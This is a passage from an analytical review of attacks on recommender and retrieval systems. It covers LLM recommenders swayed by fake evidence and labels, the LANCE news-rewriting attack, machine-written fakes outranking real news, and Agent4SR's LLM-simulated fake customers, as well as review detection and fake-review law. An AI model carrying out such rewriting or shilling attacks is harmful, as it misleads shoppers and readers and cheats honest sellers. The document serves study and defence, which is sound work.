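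The seller's formula gives equal weight to every user's score, including the scores of people who have no use for the product. This suggests a way to distinguish manipulation from honest marketing, which should mostly attract people the product suits. Manipulation should also raise the product on other people's lists. None of the four studies separated these two groups of users, and none measured whether people bought the promoted items or were satisfied with them. Zhang and colleagues did find that overall recommendation quality barely changed, so a platform that monitors only overall quality would miss the attack. The finding also suggests that the promoted items rarely displaced the products that users went on to choose.

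False evidence may raise a product's place more than either careful wording or hype. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested LLMs that choose between products from their descriptions. A well-known brand competed against a fictional one with identical specifications, and only the fictional brand had persuasive copy. Copy that offered apparent evidence, such as a clinical trial or customer testimonials, ended the known brand's lead 50% to 73% of the time, compared with 9.6% to 12.9% for sales pressure, such as a warning of limited stock.

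The study describes this as an effect of marketing language alone, but a clinical trial would be a good reason to prefer the product if the trial were real. The models went wrong because they counted a made-up trial in the product's favor as readily as they might have counted a real one, with only the seller's claim as evidence.

A false signal of popularity can have the same effect. In a case from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best of several products, citing its construction and thermal properties. After the researchers added a fake "Amazon's Choice" label to a worse product, the model chose that one instead. This is a single example. A platform could easily check such a label, since it awards the label itself, but checking whether a soap is quad-milled would be much harder.

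Even accurate rewrites can harm other sellers, because each user's list has a fixed number of places and a product that gains one displaces another. The experiments rewrote the descriptions of at most a tenth of the catalogue. If most sellers tuned their descriptions to the same recommender, many of the gains would cancel out, and a seller who kept a plain, accurate description could lose places.

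## Why do news recommenders promote some machine-written stories?

News recommenders depend heavily on text because most stories go stale before many people have clicked on them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LANCE* that most of the articles a news recommender has to rank were not in its training data. An article's ID number is therefore almost useless to the recommender, which has to rely on the text instead. Publishers, including dishonest ones, write that text, so they have more control over their ranking than most sellers do.

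### Machine-written stories in a simulated news feed

Hu and colleagues wanted to find out whether machine-written fakes benefit from this, but no public dataset recorded both which stories were false and who had read them. They therefore adapted GossipCop, the collection of fact-checked celebrity news, which also records who spread each story on Twitter. They counted every tweet, retweet or comment as a sign of interest. Their version contained 14,248 real stories, 4,592 fake ones and 46,910 interactions by 5,000 users. In each test, a recommender received up to ten stories that a user had shared and ranked 20 candidates, ten real and ten fake, including the story that the user shared next.

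They tested two well-known recommenders, LSTUR and NRMS, both of which used BERT to process the text. BERT stayed fixed during training, and only the layers on top of it learned from users' behaviour.

GPT-4o mini and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then wrote new versions of the stories. They produced three versions of each fake story: a paraphrase, a rewrite meant to be more convincing, and a new story based on the original's title and some of its sentences. They only paraphrased the real stories, because freer rewriting might have made them false. People checked a sample of 400 machine versions and found that all the paraphrases and convincing rewrites described the same events as the originals, as did at least 90% of the stories based on a title and some sentences.

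When every story was human-written, real news took 56.62% of the top five places on LSTUR and fake news took 43.37%. Hu and colleagues express this lead as the relative advantage of real news:

(real share − fake share) / fake share = (56.62 − 43.37) / 43.37 = 30.6%

A list of five would have, on average, about 2.8 real stories and 2.2 fake ones. The recommender couldn't check facts, so something else must have put real stories ahead, possibly the users' sharing habits. Every list of candidates was half fake, but three-quarters of the stories in the collection were real, so users probably shared real stories more often than fake ones. Training would then have rewarded any wording that real stories had in common.

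Hu and colleagues next added a machine-written version of every candidate story without retraining the recommenders. The table shows the relative advantage of real news in the top five.

| Fakes added to the lists | Llama 3.1, LSTUR | Llama 3.1, NRMS | GPT-4o mini, LSTUR | GPT-4o mini, NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 27.4% | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| Paraphrased | 13.5% | 9.4% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
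| Rewritten to convince | −0.8% | −0.6% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| Written freely from the title and excerpts | 13.7% | 8.9% | 23.0% | 26.3% |

Real news's advantage over fake news fell in every case. With Llama's convincing rewrites on LSTUR, real news took 49.80% of the top five places and fake news 50.20%, so the advantage was (49.80 − 50.20) / 50.20, or −0.8%. Hu and colleagues call real news's loss of position "truth decay".

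They then simulated what might happen as people read and shared machine-written stories, first by replacing a growing share of the stories in users' histories with machine versions. This made little difference when the machine versions were paraphrases. Real news did even worse with Llama's convincing rewrites and freely written stories, but slightly better with GPT-4o mini's freely written stories.

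Finally, they added machine-written versions of stories to the training data, as would happen when a platform retrains its recommender on recent activity. Real news kept a stable lead when the fakes were paraphrases. When the fakes were convincing rewrites, the lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When the fakes were freely written, they eventually overtook real news as the share of machine text grew. This simulation assumes that users would have shared the machine version of a story exactly as they had shared the original, which nobody tested.

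*Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar feedback loop in recommenders that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. The recommenders ranked machine-written content higher from the start. This bias grew as simulated users clicked on the content and the recommenders trained on those clicks.

### The effect of longer lists

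The fall from 30.6% overstates the harm machine text did when it first entered the lists, because the lists also doubled in length. Hu and colleagues added a second version of every story, which took each list from 20 candidates to 40, but they still measured only the top five places, now a smaller share of the list. Real news already had a smaller lead near the top before they added any machine text. On LSTUR, its lead was 37.5% in the top ten, 30.6% in the top five, and 19.2% on a score that gives more weight to the highest places within the top five.

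If the added versions had been exact copies of the originals, each copy would have received the same score as its original, and the top five places would have gone to the best two stories, their copies and one version of the third. If the share of real news changes steadily from first place to fifth, the published scores imply that real news led by only about 5% among those stories. Copying the human-written articles could therefore have cut the measured advantage on LSTUR from 30.6% to about 5%, even without machine-written text. Only Llama's convincing rewrites pushed the advantage below that level.

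The results for human-written stories support this explanation. Neither their text nor the recommender had changed, so their scores should have stayed the same. But among these stories alone, the lead of real news also fell, from about 30% to between 2% and 11%. Competition for the same five places had become tougher, and real news had a smaller lead among the highest-scoring stories.

A fairer test compares each group of machine versions with its human-written originals in the same lists. The next table shows how much larger or smaller the machine versions' share of the top five was than the originals' share, as a range across both recommenders.

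| Machine version | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real stories, paraphrased | +5% to +7% | +21% to +29% |
| Fakes, paraphrased | 0% to +3% | 0% to +8% |
| Fakes, rewritten to convince | +15% to +16% | +19% |
| Fakes, written freely | −2% to −3% | −10% to −18% |

Fake stories ranked higher when the model was asked to make them more convincing, barely higher when it paraphrased them, and lower when it could write freely. GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of real news gained the most, so machine wording did not give fake stories a general advantage.

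Of the rewrites in the table, the convincing ones helped fake stories most, but no real story received one. If a newspaper asked a language model to make its accurate reports more compelling, they might rise in the rankings as much as the fakes did. The experiment shows that a convincing rewrite can help a fake compete with real stories that were only paraphrased. That comparison may be realistic if honest publishers use these tools more cautiously.

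The results after retraining are stronger evidence of harm. The lists stayed at 40 candidates while the share of machine text grew, so longer lists can't explain why the freely written fakes overtook real news. But those fakes also differed in style from the paraphrased real stories, so the recommender could have learned to separate them by style.

### Does predictable text rank higher?

Hu and colleagues suggest that recommenders built on BERT favour text that is familiar to BERT, which they measured by perplexity (lower means more familiar). Among the human-written stories, the real ones had lower perplexity than the fakes, in line with their higher ranking. Among the machine-written stories, the fakes had lower perplexity, and their perplexity fell further when the model had more freedom in writing them.

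Their own rankings don't fit well with the explanation that recommenders favor low-perplexity text. The freely written fakes had the lowest perplexity, yet they ranked below their human-written originals when they first entered the lists. Machine-written real stories also outranked machine-written fakes in ten of the twelve comparisons, despite their higher perplexity. The explanation fits the retraining experiment better, since the freely written fakes did the most damage there. But a retrained recommender can pick up many other features of the text, so perplexity may not be the cause.

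The idea came from research on search. A neural retriever is a search program that turns queries and passages into embeddings and ranks each passage by how well its embedding matches the query's. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. The neural retriever ANCE put a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant machine version first for 24.7%. All four neural retrievers tested favoured the machine-written text on both collections. Two older programs that match words instead of embeddings favoured the human-written text.

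Dai and colleagues named this preference **source bias**. It did not seem to reflect better content, since people who compared 50 pairs of passages from each collection judged the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases. The bias was stronger in programs that re-order a shortlist. One of these put a relevant machine version first about twice as often as a relevant human-written one (39.7% against 19.7%). The machine versions had lower perplexity when measured with BERT, so Dai and colleagues proposed that retrievers built on such models match them more easily.

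Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tried to show that low perplexity causes the higher scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at six settings of temperature, which controls how often the model chooses less likely words. At lower temperatures the rewrites had lower perplexity, and ANCE gave them higher scores. In all three collections they tested, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8. With only six temperatures, though, anything else that changes steadily with temperature would produce a similar correlation.

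They also used a statistical method called instrumental variables, which estimates the effect of one thing on another by using a third that influences only the first directly. Here the third thing was whether a person or a machine had written the document. The calculation amounts to a ratio:

effect of perplexity = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

For example, if machine versions scored 2 points higher on average and had a perplexity 4 points lower, the estimated effect would be 2 / −4, or −0.5 points of score per point of perplexity. This estimate is correct only if machine writing affects the score through perplexity alone, as Wang and colleagues assume. If retrievers instead respond to formal vocabulary or a tighter focus on one topic, the calculation still attributes the whole difference to perplexity.

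Even on that assumption, the results were mixed. Of 18 estimates, covering six retrievers and three collections, 16 were negative, as the theory predicts, but only ten were statistically significant. On a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the effect. BERT first learns to fill in missing words, and engineers then train it to match queries with documents. Let L₁ be the penalty for predicting the missing words badly, which falls as a document becomes more predictable. Let L₂ be the penalty for matching, which falls as its relevance score rises. They prove that, for a relevant document with embedding d:

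∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

The derivatives describe how each penalty changes when the embedding changes slightly. Here ⊙ means multiplying position by position, and every number in K is positive. So a small change to the embedding that makes the words more predictable should also raise the relevance score.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. It replaces a standard non-linear step in the model with a linear one, and it assumes that the embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in exactly the same direction. It also assumes that training for search does not change the relationship between the embedding and the words it represents. The proof gives a plausible reason perplexity might matter, but real retrievers may not behave this way.

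If perplexity were the cause, subtracting its estimated effect from every score should remove the bias. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect on one collection and applied the correction to others, which often reduced the preference for machine text. But on the scientific papers, the retriever TAS-B had shown almost no preference before the correction, and afterwards it favoured human-written text by 23%. The effect of a given difference in perplexity evidently varies between collections.

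### What retrievers learn from training

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that all the neural retrievers in the original study had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. They tested a retriever called Contriever before and after that training. Before training, it ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 27.7% of queries and a machine-written version first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

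Training on other data could shift the preference either way. After training on human-written Wikipedia passages, Contriever ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. After training on Llama 2's rewrites of the same material, it ranked the human version first for 22.1% and the machine version first for 36.7%. Because training can reverse the preference so easily, it is unlikely to come only from what BERT learned before it was trained for search.

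Most retrievers favoured machine text after training on MS MARCO, whatever their preference beforehand. Xion and Nejdl say that this training consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but their figures don't fully support that claim. In three of eight comparisons, the retriever strongly favoured machine text before the training and favoured it less, or not at all, afterwards.

They also tested perplexity directly by checking, for each pair of human and machine versions, whether the version with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the scores, this should have happened well over half the time. It happened about half the time or less, and in only 42.2% of pairs for Contriever on the scientific abstracts. To measure the retriever's own perplexity, they attached BERT's original word-predicting component to the retrained model, and the two may no longer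 fit together well. That weakens the test, although the proof in *Perplexity Trap* assumes that they still fit.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, offer an explanation based on the relevance labels used to train retrievers. They compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection, while the other eight gave mixed results. In the MS MARCO dataset, passages labelled relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever trained on such labels can therefore learn to score passages higher for these features, which are more pronounced in machine text.

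To test this, they changed the training examples. A retriever learns by comparing a relevant passage with irrelevant ones. When the irrelevant passages were drawn from those relevant to other queries, both kinds had a similar style, and the preference for machine text nearly disappeared. On a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five) to 1 (only human text), it averaged −0.023, compared with −0.097 under standard training. The retrievers with the smaller preference also searched less accurately, so the change may have weakened more than their reliance on style.

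Perplexity by itself explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in relevance scores across 57.6 million query-document pairs (the correlation was no larger than 0.033 in absolute value). Most of those documents differed in topic, which would hide a modest effect of style. But together with the paired test by Xion and Nejdl, the result suggests that low perplexity is mostly a marker of machine text, and that retrievers' scores depend on other features that come with it.

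A news recommender uses clicks and shares as relevance labels. If readers in the training data mostly clicked on crisp, dramatic stories, the recommender may rank new stories with those qualities higher, whether or not they are true. If so, the wording that ranks well should differ between platforms, and an attacker would have to find it by experiment.

### Learning which rewrites rise

Zhao and colleagues built an attack, called LANCE, that rewrites news articles to change how recommenders rank them. They used MIND, a dataset of clicks on Microsoft News from November 2019, with 94,057 users and 65,238 articles. They chose 3,000 of the articles that the recommenders had trained on and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in 14 ways: in five writing styles, three emotional tones and six authorial personas. They then checked how each rewrite changed the article's ranking.

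A rewrite counted as a success only if it moved the article into the top places. Zhao and colleagues paired successful rewrites with failed ones and used the pairs to train Llama 3.1 8B to produce more rewrites like the successful ones. The trained model can rewrite a new article in one step, without testing different versions on the recommender. This suits news better than guided word substitution, which needs so many trials per article that the story might be out of date by the end.

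They tested LANCE on 300 articles from the following day.

| Recommender | Articles that rose above the average rank | Average rank before | Average rank after | Increase in top-50 exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 69% | 21,001 | 18,125 | 2.7 times |
| NRMS | 56% | 20,970 | 18,677 | 3.7 times |
| LSTUR | 57% | 20,811 | 19,375 | 2 times |

An average rank of 18,125 is still far too low for anyone to see the article. Average ranks near 21,000 suggest that the recommender was ordering about 42,000 articles, so a typical target moved from the middle of the list to slightly above it. The increase in exposure matters more to a publisher than the change in rank, but exposure started from a very low level.

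The attack may also work on a recommender that the attacker has never tested. The model that learned only from NAML's rankings improved the average rank on LSTUR to 19,416, almost as much as a model trained for LSTUR did. An attacker could train a model against a public recommender and use it on another. But all three recommenders used BERT and were trained on the same clicks. As with tuned product titles, the attack might do much worse on a platform with a different language model and different readers.

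Negative and neutral rewrites succeeded more often than positive ones. The recommender may have learned from earlier clicks that readers of Microsoft News tended to choose negative stories. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that negative news arouses curiosity and attracts more clicks, which raise its ranking, but clicks can't have raised the ranking of the rewritten articles because nobody clicked on them during the experiment. Zhao and colleagues also counted successes after GPT-4o had sorted the rewrites by tone, so the difference could partly reflect how many rewrites fell into each group.

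A change of tone can mislead readers without adding a false fact. For example, a report that a hospital has shortened its waiting list from 900 patients to 700 could become a story about 700 patients still waiting for treatment. Both versions are accurate, but the second leaves out the improvement. LANCE's instructions required the model to keep the original meaning. Zhao and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-4o which of three texts best preserved an article's meaning: LANCE's rewrite, a rewrite by the earlier attack ATR, or an unrelated article from the same category. GPT-4o chose LANCE's rewrite most often, but the rewrite could still have changed important facts, because it only had to preserve the meaning better than the other two texts.

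LANCE doesn't need a commercial model to write its trial rewrites. When Llama 3.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the attack was weaker on NAML and NRMS but stronger on LSTUR, where the average rank improved to 18,732.

These experiments also provide another test of the perplexity explanation. The table compares several ways of rewriting the same articles for NAML.

| Text | Perplexity | Average rank |
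|---|---|---|
| Original | 144.3 | 21,001 |
| GPT-4o, no feedback | 124.3 | 22,193 |
| Llama 3.1, no feedback | 74.6 | 21,828 |
| ATR | 179.7 | 20,604 |
| LANCE | 79.6 | 18,125 |

The plain Llama rewrites were the most predictable, yet they ranked lower than the originals. ATR's rewrites were less predictable than the originals and ranked higher. LANCE and plain Llama produced text with nearly the same perplexity, but their average ranks differed by about 3,700 places. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, and the BERT model inside the recommender might give different values. Even so, perplexity would not easily explain the gap between LANCE and plain Llama. Unlike plain Llama, LANCE had learned which rewrites rose in the rankings.

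### Why plain rewriting helped in one study and hurt in another

In *LANCE*, plain rewriting by GPT-4o lowered an article's average rank on all three recommenders. Hu and colleagues, however, found that machine-written versions took slightly more than half of the top five places in every comparison. Both teams used LSTUR and NRMS, so the basic design of the recommender can't explain why their results conflict.

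The two studies' results differ partly because the teams measured different things. An average rank over tens of thousands of articles can worsen because some rewrites fall a long way, even while others reach the top. This happened on NAML, where GPT-4o's rewrites worsened the average rank by about 1,200 places but increased exposure in the top 50 by about half. On that recommender, the two studies' results for the top of the list roughly agree. On NRMS and LSTUR, however, GPT-4o's rewrites also reduced exposure slightly, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference.

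The lists also differed. Hu and colleagues placed each machine version next to its original in a list of 40, so a tiny difference in score could decide which ranked higher. In the LANCE experiments, the rewrite replaced the original and was ranked against the entire pool. A slight but consistent preference for machine wording would show up clearly in the first test but might be too small to detect in the second.

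The recommenders also used BERT differently. Hu and colleagues kept it fixed, which preserved any biases from its original training, while Zhao and colleagues trained it further on readers' clicks, which could have weakened or replaced those biases. The readers differed too. One dataset records people spreading celebrity gossip on Twitter and the other records people clicking on general news, so wording that attracts one group may not attract the other.

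The amount of text probably also mattered. In the LANCE experiments, the attacker could change only an article's title and abstract, and NRMS and LSTUR did not use the abstract. A plain rewrite of a short headline can easily remove the word that connected the story to a reader's interests. This may also explain why ATR improved the average rank on NAML but slightly worsened it on NRMS and LSTUR.

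Imitating popular items did not transfer well from shopping to news either. Zhao and colleagues tried an approach like TextSimu's, showing GPT-4o popular articles from the same category as the target. On NAML the average rank was 22,097, hardly better than the 22,193 without those examples and still worse than the original. They suggest that popular news topics change too quickly for earlier popular stories to be a useful guide. The patterns LANCE learned might also go out of date, since its targets came from the day after the recommenders' training data ended.

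## What do machine-written reviews and simulated customers add?

Shoppers can discount a product's description because they know the seller wrote it, but a review seems to come from a customer with nothing to gain. In *Fake and misleading reviews* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, cites a survey in which 89% of UK adults said they use reviews when researching a product or service.

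The text of a review can also influence a recommender, although some recommenders learn only from star ratings. In one common design, a user's embedding depends partly on the reviews they have written, and a product's embedding depends partly on the reviews it has received. Suppose a false review praises a heavy tent as light. A shopper who reads the review may believe it. Even if no shopper reads it, the recommender may start showing the tent to people whose own reviews mention light gear.

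### Can people or language models spot them?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell machine-written reviews from human ones. They took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25, imitating the length, slang and occasional mistakes of real reviews. A survey company selected 288 participants to resemble the UK's adult population. The participants saw the reviews one at a time and marked each as real or fake.

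Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They marked 35.8% of the machine-written reviews and 34.2% of the human-written ones as fake, so authorship made almost no difference to their answers. There is also little sign that a minority could tell the two apart. Random guessing on all 50 reviews would have produced scores with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8. Participants still rated their confidence at 67 on average, and the more confident ones were no more accurate.

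Meng and colleagues then gave the task to seven leading language models from early 2025, three times each. Reported accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and on average the models detected 9% of the machine-written reviews. Grok-3 scored 50% by labelling every review real, since half of them were. The o1 model correctly classified its own reviews once in 75 attempts. Newer models may do better, as they did with fake news articles.

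The lowest reported accuracy, 35.6% for Gemma 3, is doubtful. With equal numbers of human and machine-written reviews, a model's overall accuracy should equal the average of its accuracy on the two kinds. Gemma 3 correctly identified 80% of the human reviews and 6.7% of the machine-written ones, which averages 43.3%.

People and models made different mistakes. People were more likely to call a review fake the more stars it gave, whether a person or a model had written it. Their accuracy therefore rose with star rating on machine-written reviews (correlation 0.75) and fell on human-written ones (−0.72). Most models tended to label reviews as real, especially long ones, so their accuracy rose with length on human-written reviews (0.85) and fell on machine-written ones (−0.47). DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. It flagged 61% of human-written reviews as fake but only 31% of machine-written ones,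 so it was wrong more often than right.

People's distrust of praise leaves them more exposed to fake criticism, which a seller might aim at a competitor. The CMA partly reinforces this habit by warning shoppers about reviews that seem too slick and telling them that three- and four-star reviews are unlikely to be fake. The second tip has some basis, since a 2023 study for the UK government, cited by Meng and colleagues, found that most fake reviews are positive. But o1's reviews averaged 3.9 stars and included deliberate mistakes, so a forger could easily produce text that passes both tests.

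Reviews offer few clues to whether a machine wrote them because they are short and informal. Meng and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews and found that the average length was 30 words, and a tenth had fewer than about four. Statistical evidence of authorship accumulates with each word. Grover's text could be detected because it lacked unlikely words. Their absence is strong evidence in a long article, but 29% of 30-word human texts would also lack them by chance (0.96³⁰). Fact-checking doesn't help much either, since only the buyer knows whether a lid started leaking in the second week.

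A program trained for the task can still find clues that people and general-purpose models miss. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained a RoBERTa detector on a collection that included machine-written reviews of Google services and businesses. It reached an F1 score of 99.98% on further examples of the kind of data it was trained on, but did worse on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from the RAID benchmark. The detector may therefore have learned patterns specific to certain models, instructions or kinds of text, and a platform doesn't know which of these a forger has used.

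Another weakness of the study by Meng and colleagues is that some of its "real" reviews may have been fake. The government study estimated that at least one in ten reviews on shopping sites with third-party sellers is probably fake, counting reviews by paid human writers as fake. At that rate, two or three of the 25 Amazon reviews would not describe a genuine experience. Participants were asked to recognise machine writing, which is only part of what a shopper needs to know.

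### Fake customers with consistent tastes

A shop can examine an account's whole history as well as a single review. Older shilling attacks gave fake users crude histories, such as random products with average ratings or a list of bestsellers with top marks. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation*, added generated reviews to attack recommenders whose workings the attacker can't see. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) continues that line of work.

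*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent4SR, an attack in which a language model simulates the entire customer. The attack starts with the product the attacker wants to promote. The model invents a person who might love it, with an age, job, interests and reviewing habits. It then checks whether this person would want the product, and tries again if not. Finally, it selects a varied group from many such characters.

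The fake customers all give the product a top rating and a positive review. They also browse other products, then rate and review some that suit their invented tastes. The model uses each customer's earlier choices to keep later ones consistent. The attacker doesn't need the shop's internal data or any feedback from the recommender.

The reviews of other products also help to promote the target. In each one, the model mentions something the product has in common with the target. In one example, it adds the descriptions "peripheral device" and "deeply immersive" to a review of a game controller because both also fit the target. If real customers buy the controller, a recommender that uses reviews may infer that they would like the target too.

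Gu and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-4o mini on Amazon data for books, car products and pet supplies. They chose ten products at random to promote and added one fake customer for every 20 real ones. Two of the four recommenders, NMF and NeuNMF, used only ratings. The other two also used review text, which they combined with user and item numbers either early or late in their calculations.

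The table shows exposure in users' top ten after the attack, with the best result from any older attack in brackets. The last row gives the exposure of an average product.

| Recommender | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, ratings only | 18.9% (18.9%) | 6.2% (3.2%) | 9.3% (11.6%) |
| NeuNMF, ratings only | 5.5% (4.4%) | 2.3% (1.4%) | 18.9% (15.8%) |
| Reviews combined early | 1.12% (0.74%) | 0.32% (0.28%) | 2.69% (2.32%) |
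| Reviews combined late | 0.63% (0.57%) | 0.31% (0.33%) | 2.10% (2.05%) |
| Average product | 0.28% | 0.32% | 1.92% |

Agent4SR beat every older attack in ten of the twelve comparisons, though the difference was negligible against NMF on the book data. This is a demanding standard because the best older attack varied from case to case, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

The attack was much weaker against the recommenders that use review text. It gave car products only about average exposure, and pet supplies only slightly more. Against these recommenders it worked best for books, where 172 fake customers put the typical target on about 39 of 3,441 users' lists, compared with 10 for an average book. On NMF, the same attack reached about 650 lists. Using review text may make a recommender harder to manipulate with ratings, but these systems differ in too many other ways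 to be sure.

Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time, using the book data. On the recommender that combined reviews early, exposure fell from 1.12% to 0.78% when the reviews no longer mentioned features of the target, and to 0.72% when there was no review text at all. Nearly all of the reviews' effect therefore came from the mentions of those features rather than from fluent text. On the other recommender, removing the text made little difference (0.63% to 0.58%), while giving the fake customers random personalities reduced exposure to 0.44%. All these differences are small in absolute terms, and the largest, 0.4 percentage points, amounts to about 14 users.

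The attack worked better on the least active fifth of users than on users overall, and better for the least popular fifth of products than for random ones. The recommender has little genuine data about these users and products to outweigh the false data.

A consistent taste should also make fake customers harder to detect. Gu and colleagues ran two existing programs for finding fake users, and both did worse against Agent4SR than against any of the older attacks. But such programs mostly examine ratings, and Gu and colleagues did not study detection from the text. A program that compares reviews might detect the planted features if more than a hundred new customers mention the same few qualities in reviews of unrelated products.

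Like other shilling attacks, this one needs many accounts (500,000 on a site with ten million customers), and a shop that verifies purchases would make each account more expensive. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes brokers who recruit reviewers through Facebook and pay them with free products or commission. A language model could save such a broker the cost of writing reviews, but the broker would still need accounts and, on many sites, purchases.

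### How many reviews do machines write?

Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports an overall estimate from Pangram, a company that sells machine-text detection. A TechRadar article, apparently about the same study, puts the share at 1.7% for popular garden products and just over 5% in some other categories.

The estimate depends on how many machine-written reviews the detector misses and how many human ones it wrongly flags. The true share can be worked out as follows:

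true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 3% of reviews. If its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the true share is (3 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2.2%. If its recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true share is 5.8%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much the estimate can vary with the detector's accuracy.

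Even an exact figure for machine-written reviews would not give the share of fake ones, because an honest customer may ask a language model to tidy up their opinion. According to TechRadar, 93% of the flagged reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label. Those reviews could come from honest buyers who used a model, or from buyers whose purchases were refunded by brokers. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 56% of the rest. Paid praise would produce such a difference, but so would satisfied customers using a model to save effort.

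The UK government estimates that at least one in ten reviews is fake, but that figure doesn't separate reviews written by machines from those written by people. The CMA also lists a claim by a company called Truth Engine that up to 50% of online reviews are fake, but the CMA did not measure this itself.

Fake reviews may be concentrated in particular places. Fortune (2024) reported that DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection to advertisers, had found tens of thousands of AI-written reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps. That count can't be converted to a rate without the total number of reviews examined, but it suggests that an average across popular products could miss the worst abuse.

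### What the law forbids

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews in force since 21 October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that a review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product, or materially misrepresents their experience. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) notes that this includes AI-generated reviews. A review from an invented customer like those in Agent4SR would clearly be fake under this rule. Spero describes leaving any AI-generated review as illegal under US federal law, which is too broad, because a real buyer's review would not be fake if they used a model to describe a real experience.

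The rule also bars businesses from paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, and from presenting a review site they control as independent. Company insiders must disclose their connection when they post reviews. Businesses may not use intimidation to suppress criticism or buy fake followers or likes. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, its first public action under the rule, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out that the letters were not findings that anyone had broken the rule. In April 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. The FTC alleged that the company had rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post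 fake ones. In May, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised local repair firms that didn't exist and posted five-star reviews for them.

A larger settlement followed on 24 November. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the FTC accused the clothing retailer of misleading customers about delivery times, reviews and the origin of its cotton. The settlement prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews, and the company did not admit liability. D'Innocenzio doesn't mention the fake-review rule or AI, so the case offers little evidence of how the FTC would treat machine-written reviews.

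In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and unlabelled paid reviews since April 2025. It also bans businesses from hiding negative reviews or presenting misleading star ratings. Sites that publish reviews must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" against fakes, and the law firm Cripps explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects more of larger and riskier platforms. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), says publishers should at least have ways to detect, investigate and, where appropriate, remove suspicious reviews. The CMA can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

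The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust, then checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54, of which 90% made changes. In March 2026 it opened five investigations. It is examining whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, and whether Just Eat's system inflated star ratings. The other two cases concern one-star reviews that the review company Feefo moderated and that may not have appeared on the car-sales site Autotrader. None of this alleged conduct requires a language model. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that all five investigations were still open in October.

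Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews and ratings. Osborne reports that one question is whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site. The Bureau has made no finding against the company.

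## Can the same kind of text mislead search engines and AI assistants?

When someone asks a chatbot with web access about the news, a search program first finds relevant passages, often by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of the question. A language model then uses the best few passages to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Some recommenders use it too, with product or film descriptions in place of web pages.

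To affect the answer, a misleading text has to get through both stages:

chance of a misleading answer = chance of retrieval × chance that the model relies on the text once retrieved

If the search retrieves a false page for 40% of questions, and the model relies on it in a quarter of those cases, the page distorts 10% of answers. Using retrieved pages helps a forger because a new page can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, without anyone retraining the model. But the search often retrieves accurate pages too, which the model can compare with the false one.

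### Ranking false health pages above accurate ones

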